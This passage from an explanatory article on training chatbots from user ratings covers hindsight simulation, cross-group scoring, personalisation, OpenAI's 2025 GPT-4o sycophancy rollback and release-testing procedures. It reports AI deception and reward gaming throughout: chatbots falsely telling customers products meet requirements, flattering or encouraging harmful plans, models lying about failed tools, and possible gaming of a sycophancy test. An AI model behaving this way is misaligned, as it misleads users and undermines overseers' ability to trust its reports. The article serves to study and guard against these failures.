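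When chatbots were trained on ratings given right after the decision, simulated customers' satisfaction rose, but their true benefit fell below zero. The chatbots had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. In an alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulated the outcome before the rating was given. For example, the customer might discover that the television lacked 8K. With this method, both satisfaction and true benefit rose.

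Next, 200 people tried the scenarios. Each talked to a Llama 3 chatbot trained in one of the two ways, made a decision and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
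| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, the people tested the finished chatbots. A language model supplied all the training ratings, and the chatbots' answers in the human test were written in advance.

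The method separates the rating from the chatbot's promises. A customer who rates immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false promise doesn't improve the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulation can still teach errors. If the simulating model also treated two weeks' notice as enough for the tenant in the lease example, it would show her landlord accepting the notice, and the wrong answer would earn a good rating.

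They also report that training on shopping alone made the model less sycophantic in general. This claim overstates a small drop in sycophancy, from 0.685 to 0.667 on the benchmark they used. Hallucination scores improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better).

Instead of simulating outcomes, a company with real users can contact a random sample of them once the outcome is likely to be known, for example after the tenant's moving date. By then it may have deployed many newer versions of the model, so the replies are better suited to correcting the reward model than to training the main model directly. Asking later also doesn't help when users never learn what happened. Participants in the shop who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could keep its high rating.

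### When groups of users disagree

People can want different answers even when they know all the consequences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that their preferences varied widely. Adding up everyone's ratings settles these differences in favour of the largest or most active group.

In an invented example, 1,000 people rate two answers to the same question. They belong to two groups that usually disagree.

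| Answer | Approval among 900 raters | Approval among 100 others | Pooled approval | Approval in the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Pooling picks A, while a rule that requires majority support in both groups picks B. The second rule satisfies 50 more people in the small group but 180 fewer in the large one. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a question about immigration policy, where a shared chatbot should be acceptable to both sides, but not for a choice between two pasta recipes. The rule also needs enough raters in each group. If the smaller group had only 10 raters and 7 approved of B, the true approval rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

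#### The Community Notes formula

The social network X already uses cross-group support in Community Notes, which lets users add explanations to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

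$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is compared with others. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. The system estimates viewpoints from past ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

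If $\mu$ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and the two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1, then answer A above has a viewpoint of 0.35 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, because 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.90 for the large group and 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.35 = 0.20 for the small one. Answer B has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.20, so it ranks higher. In practice, the estimated viewpoints would also depend on how people had rated other notes.

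Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using this score to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the system would calculate the score from those predictions. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, but they have not tested it. Applying it to a chatbot would be harder, because normally only the person who asked sees the answer. A chatbot company would have to show private conversations to other people, with permission, or rely on predicted reactions from groups that never saw the answer.

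#### Agreement is not truth

People who disagree about politics can share a misconception. Suppose 80% of both groups believe that antibiotics cure colds. An answer that repeats this belief might get 80% approval in each group, while a correction might get 30%. On the same assumptions as before, the false answer would easily beat the correction on helpfulness, with a score of 0.30 against −0.20.

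The rule can also reject a true answer that one side dislikes. If a correct answer gets 95% approval in one group and 35% in the other, its helpfulness score is 0.15. A vague answer with 70% approval in both groups scores 0.20. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on the score might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches, which addresses the blandness but not the inaccuracy.

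Support across groups is harder to win by flattery than approval from one group, because an answer that panders to one side loses support on the other. This support is most useful for judging tone, balance and which considerations to mention. Where evidence can settle a question, the developer should check the facts first and use ratings only to choose among correct answers.

### Personal settings and shared updates

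People who disagree about taste don't all need the same answer. If the 900 people in the example got answer A and the other 100 got answer B, 88% of all raters would be satisfied, more than if everyone got the same answer. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised to let users choose between personalities and adjust the chatbot during a conversation.

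A personal setting gives control to the person it affects. Someone who always wants vegan recipes can have them without changing the answers others receive. But the 88% measures only approval, so if A were a falsehood that the 900 liked to hear, personalisation would give it to the people most willing to believe it.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Under their condition for lock-in, the weights that one user and a personal AI give each other's estimates would have to multiply to more than 1. The user would have to trust the AI about as much as their own judgment, and the AI rely on the user to a similar degree. With 100 users, weights just above a tenth are enough. The threshold is much higher for a personal AI, but an AI that learns from only one person's reactions is also more likely to reach it.

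A private echo chamber is harder to notice. When a shared model repeats a false claim, some of its users will know better and may complain, but nobody else sees the mistake if a personal version repeats it only to the person who believes it. Li and colleagues therefore think shared, non-personalised sources will become more important as people get more of their information through personal AI systems.

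The Spec sets the same limit, committing OpenAI to never let personalisation override anything above the guideline level, which includes truthfulness. A developer can test this by asking the same factual questions with a user's settings on and off, and checking that the facts stay the same even if the wording changes.

It also matters whether the user chose the setting. A company that infers preferences from clicks and keeps them hidden learns about the user but gives her little control. Williams and colleagues showed how a model can use notes about users' preferences to pick out people who reward harmful advice. Storing learned preferences as readable text would let users correct them, for example by deleting the note "likes to hear that she is right".

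## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Only the company can withdraw a new set of weights, although users can delete notes about themselves. The company should therefore decide before each release which test results would stop it. The best-documented case of a company getting this decision wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The GPT-4o update

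For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. According to OpenAI, the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), originally reported for The New York Times, describes how OpenAI chose the final version of the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

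Choosing the model with the best approval and return rates is itself a form of optimisation, and it could favour flattery even if no candidate had trained on ratings. The product team tracked how often users came back, and the A/B test influenced which model everyone got. Retention may therefore have affected the choice even if, as Lambert (2025) says in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the people who train chatbots' behaviour don't consider it at all.

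OpenAI says some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off or worried about its tone, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never formally objected, but in the second, staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

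OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It was studying emotional reliance but did not use that research in release decisions, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against some testers' impressions, and it relied on the scores.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
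| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users, and chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday and Sunday | Users complain about absurd flattery; OpenAI concludes by Sunday that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
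| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

#### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI knew directly that it had added the new reward, that its tests had looked good, that it had no test for sycophancy, and that it had launched the update despite testers' doubts. It is less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, may have combined to cause it. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift.

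Testing each change alone can miss harm that the changes cause together. Suppose the primary reward gives agreement with a false belief 0.5 points less than a correction, and each of three changes raises the reward for agreement by 0.2 points. Agreement still earns 0.3 points less than a correction with any one change, but 0.1 points more with all three. If the reference model agrees 10% of the time and β is 0.1, training with one change lowers agreement to 0.6%, while training with all three raises it to 23%.

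Other explanations put more blame on the ratings. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users liked. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. These explanations are plausible, but none of the accounts compares the update with and without the new reward, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

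#### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Such reports don't establish that a chatbot caused a crisis, and HH reached all users for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and that at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from it.

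### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and it did so for its next default model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a test that uses a fixed set of messages that might provoke sycophancy. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

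OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. It doesn't say whether the same scoring method produced the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to get good scores from that method. Still, Digital Trends mentions two outside studies that also found progress. In one, by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. In the other, by the nonprofit lab Transluce, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

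It is harder to tell whether OpenAI tested every later update for sycophancy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, on an October 2025 update, introduced a test for emotional reliance, a related problem. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, covers emotional reliance, self-harm and factual errors but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results.

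OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The August 2026 update was close to such a case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new model's messages broke OpenAI's safety policies, compared with 3.3% for the June version. OpenAI released the update anyway, after live tests showed no increase in undesirable responses.

This case differed from April 2025 because the live tests looked for harmful responses instead of measuring popularity, the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the May version (14.8%). But harmful responses are rare in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations it checked. It says it will investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed, as it also said three months earlier in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

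OpenAI now uses some behaviour tests to block a model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these rules because of the model's hacking ability, so they don't show that a tester who finds a chatbot too flattering could stop a release.

OpenAI has made more progress on its promise to describe even small updates and their limitations. The October 2025 addendum compares two versions of the same default model, and the August 2026 card reports the decline on self-harm alongside scores for stored versions from May and June.

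The promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is hard to check, and the company's commercial goals may conflict with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under such pressure should write its release rules before it sees the usage figures.

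### A release procedure

The steps proposed below draw on the GPT-4o case and the experiments with simulated users. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Before training, write down the tests, the largest acceptable decline on each, and who can stop the release.
2. Run fixed tests of sycophancy, honesty and unrated skills on the combined candidate, and compare it with both the current version and the original.
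3. Have experts talk to the candidate and record their verdicts before they see any user ratings. Give them the power to block it.
4. Run a small live test. Break the results down by group and read a random sample of conversations.
5. Release the update in stages, such as 1%, 10% and 50% of users, with enough time between stages for complaints to arrive.
6. Keep an earlier version ready to deploy, and decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback.

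#### Designing the fixed tests

A sycophancy test should use a graded scale, because a model can refuse a request and still flatter the user. In the Gemini study by Keough, whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. The test should also cover more than harmful requests. Without special instructions, the models averaged 3.27 out of 5 for sycophancy when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, but 1.72 when users asked for help with something unethical.

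To test honesty, a developer can make a task impossible and check whether the model admits it. OpenAI did this by disabling a browsing tool or making it return errors. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, the rates were 87% and 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and missing images, so a developer should reserve some kinds of failure for testing.

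Some problems appear only in long conversations, so OpenAI tests models with simulated users whose messages depend on the model's previous answers. It counts every answer that breaks the rules instead of judging only the last one. Users' complaints can also supply test questions. For example, OpenAI measures factual errors on past conversations in which users flagged a mistake.

#### When testers disagree with the numbers

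The GPT-4o case suggests that testers should be able to block an update, but it is only one case, and it was chosen because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had worried about updates that proved harmless. If every vague objection could permanently stop a release, a company might lose many good updates.

A compromise is to pause the release when someone objects and test whether the objection is right. If testers say that a model praises users too much, a developer can collect a few hundred requests and compare the old and new models' answers without revealing which model wrote which. For the GPT-4o update, this would have delayed the release by a few days, whereas launching exposed all of ChatGPT's users to the problem. If managers overrule an objection after such a test, they should record their reasons so that they can later check whose judgment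 was better.

### Why averages mislead

Harm to a small group can slightly raise the average rating, as in the earlier example with vulnerable users. A second invented example shows when a live test would detect this. Again, 2% of users want encouragement for a harmful plan. The old model discourages them, and 40% of them approve of its answers. The new model encourages them, and 90% approve. Nothing changes for anyone else.

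| Users | Share of users | Approval of the old model | Approval of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a harmful plan | 2% | 40% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| All users | 100% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

Overall approval rises by one point. With 10,000 rated conversations for each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 points, so the company might attribute the rise to chance. In the 2% of conversations where approval rises by 50 points, each model would have about 200 rated conversations and the margin would be about 8 points, so the rise would clearly not be due to chance.

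A subgroup check should therefore flag large rises in approval as well as falls, and someone should read the conversations behind them. It is hard to know which groups to check, but topic and conversation length are reasonable places to start. So are stored notes about the user, which the simulated therapy chatbot used to choose whom to encourage. Heavy users are another group to check, because the participants who used ChatGPT most in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

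Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and a developer compares 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to differ by chance. The developer can repeat the comparison for those groups on new conversations before acting.

A behaviour can be concentrated in a small share of a model's responses, as a harmless quirk in ChatGPT shows. OpenAI accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". It therefore used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

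### How many conversations to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen conversations is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95%, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of conversations therefore requires about 3,000 conversations, and one that occurs in 0.01% requires about 30,000. These numbers assume that the reader always recognises the behaviour. A reader who notices it only half the time needs twice as many.

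Rare problems can still affect many people. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. A random sample would need about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Seeing a behaviour once doesn't show that an update made it more common. Suppose a company plans to withdraw an update if it doubles the rate of some kind of harmful answer. For an 80% chance of detecting that change, the company needs about 2,300 conversations from each version if the old rate is 1%, and about 23,500 if it is 0.1%. A rule like this is therefore useful only if the company checks enough conversations to detect the increase.

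Automated classifiers can reduce the number of conversations people need to read. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a classifier flags 1% of all conversations, including 80% of those with the behaviour. Then 8% of the flagged conversations contain it, and reading 36 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. But this works only for behaviours someone already knows to look for, so people still need to read a random sample.

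### Making a rollback work

The GPT-4o case shows that a company needs to choose its fallback version carefully. Before each launch, it should run the current tests on several stored versions, including the ones it considers safe. If the most recent stored version has the same fault as the update, the company can decide in advance how much maths or coding skill it would give up to restore an older one.

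How quickly a company can withdraw an update also matters. OpenAI took about a day to complete its rollback because it wanted to keep the service stable. A company can roll back faster if it leaves the old version running for a small share of users, which also lets it keep comparing the two versions. Changing the system prompt is faster but, as OpenAI notes, has a more limited effect than further training.

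After a company restores the old weights, the withdrawn version's conversations and ratings may still be in the data for the next round, and any notes it wrote about users may still be in memory. The company should set both aside until someone has checked them. Models already in training may also carry the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than the version before it, which employees noticed as soon as they began testing it.

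### How fast can a loop safely run?

A short cycle keeps the training data close to on-policy and lets the company correct a visible mistake within hours, and a bad version may not stay in use for long. But a company can gain only so much by shortening the cycle. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data, the training signal at Cursor is noisy and needs large batches. A product with few users might need days or weeks to collect enough reactions for one useful update.

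Human review also limits how often a model can be updated. At two minutes each, reading 3,000 conversations takes 100 hours. Three people could do that for a weekly release. If a new version came out every five hours, as at Cursor, it would take 20 people reading without a break, and they would finish just as the next version replaced the one they had reviewed. Automatic tests can run that fast, but they cover only known problems.

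Rapid releases can also hide a gradual change, such as Composer's drift towards asking questions instead of editing. If, hypothetically, edits fell by 1% with each version, the drop between consecutive versions would not stand out, but after a week of five-hour cycles edits would have fallen by 28%.

How often developers can safely update a model therefore depends on how soon users discover a failure, as does the chance of exposing a cheating model. Updating every few hours may be reasonable for a coding assistant if slower checks cover security flaws, but not for a model that gives advice about health, money or relationships, because that advice may take weeks to go wrong.

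A company can also train new versions more often than it releases them to all users. For example, it could give frequent updates to a small group of volunteers and release a version to everyone else only once a week, after people have reviewed it. This keeps some of the benefit of fresh data. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the reviewed version still needs its own live test.

### Warning signs and responses

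The causes in the table are likely explanations, and a developer should check them before choosing a permanent fix.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise, but expert testers feel uneasy | Users reward tone or agreement that the tests don't measure | Pause the release and turn the concern into a test |
| Approval jumps in one small group | The model tells that group what it wants to hear | Hold the rollout and read the group's conversations |
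| A fixed test gets worse, but the live test shows no change | The fixed test is unusually hard, or the live test is too small to detect rare harm | Calculate what the live test could have detected; enlarge it before releasing more widely |
| Several changes pass alone, but the combined model behaves differently | Together they outweigh a reward that kept the behaviour in check | Remove one change at a time and retest |
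| Complaints about the same behaviour appear within days of launch | No release test covers it | Restore the earlier version, then add the complaints to the tests |
| The fault remains after a rollback | The earlier version had it too, or stored notes preserve it | Test older versions and review the notes |
| An odd habit spreads from one mode to others | A faulty reward, followed by training on the affected answers | Remove the reward, filter the data and check models already in training |
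| Each update looks fine, but the model is far from the original | Small changes add up | Stop releases and compare against the original; restart from a clean version if necessary |
| Reviewers are still reading about versions that users no longer have | The cycle is faster than human review | Release less often, or limit fast updates to volunteers |
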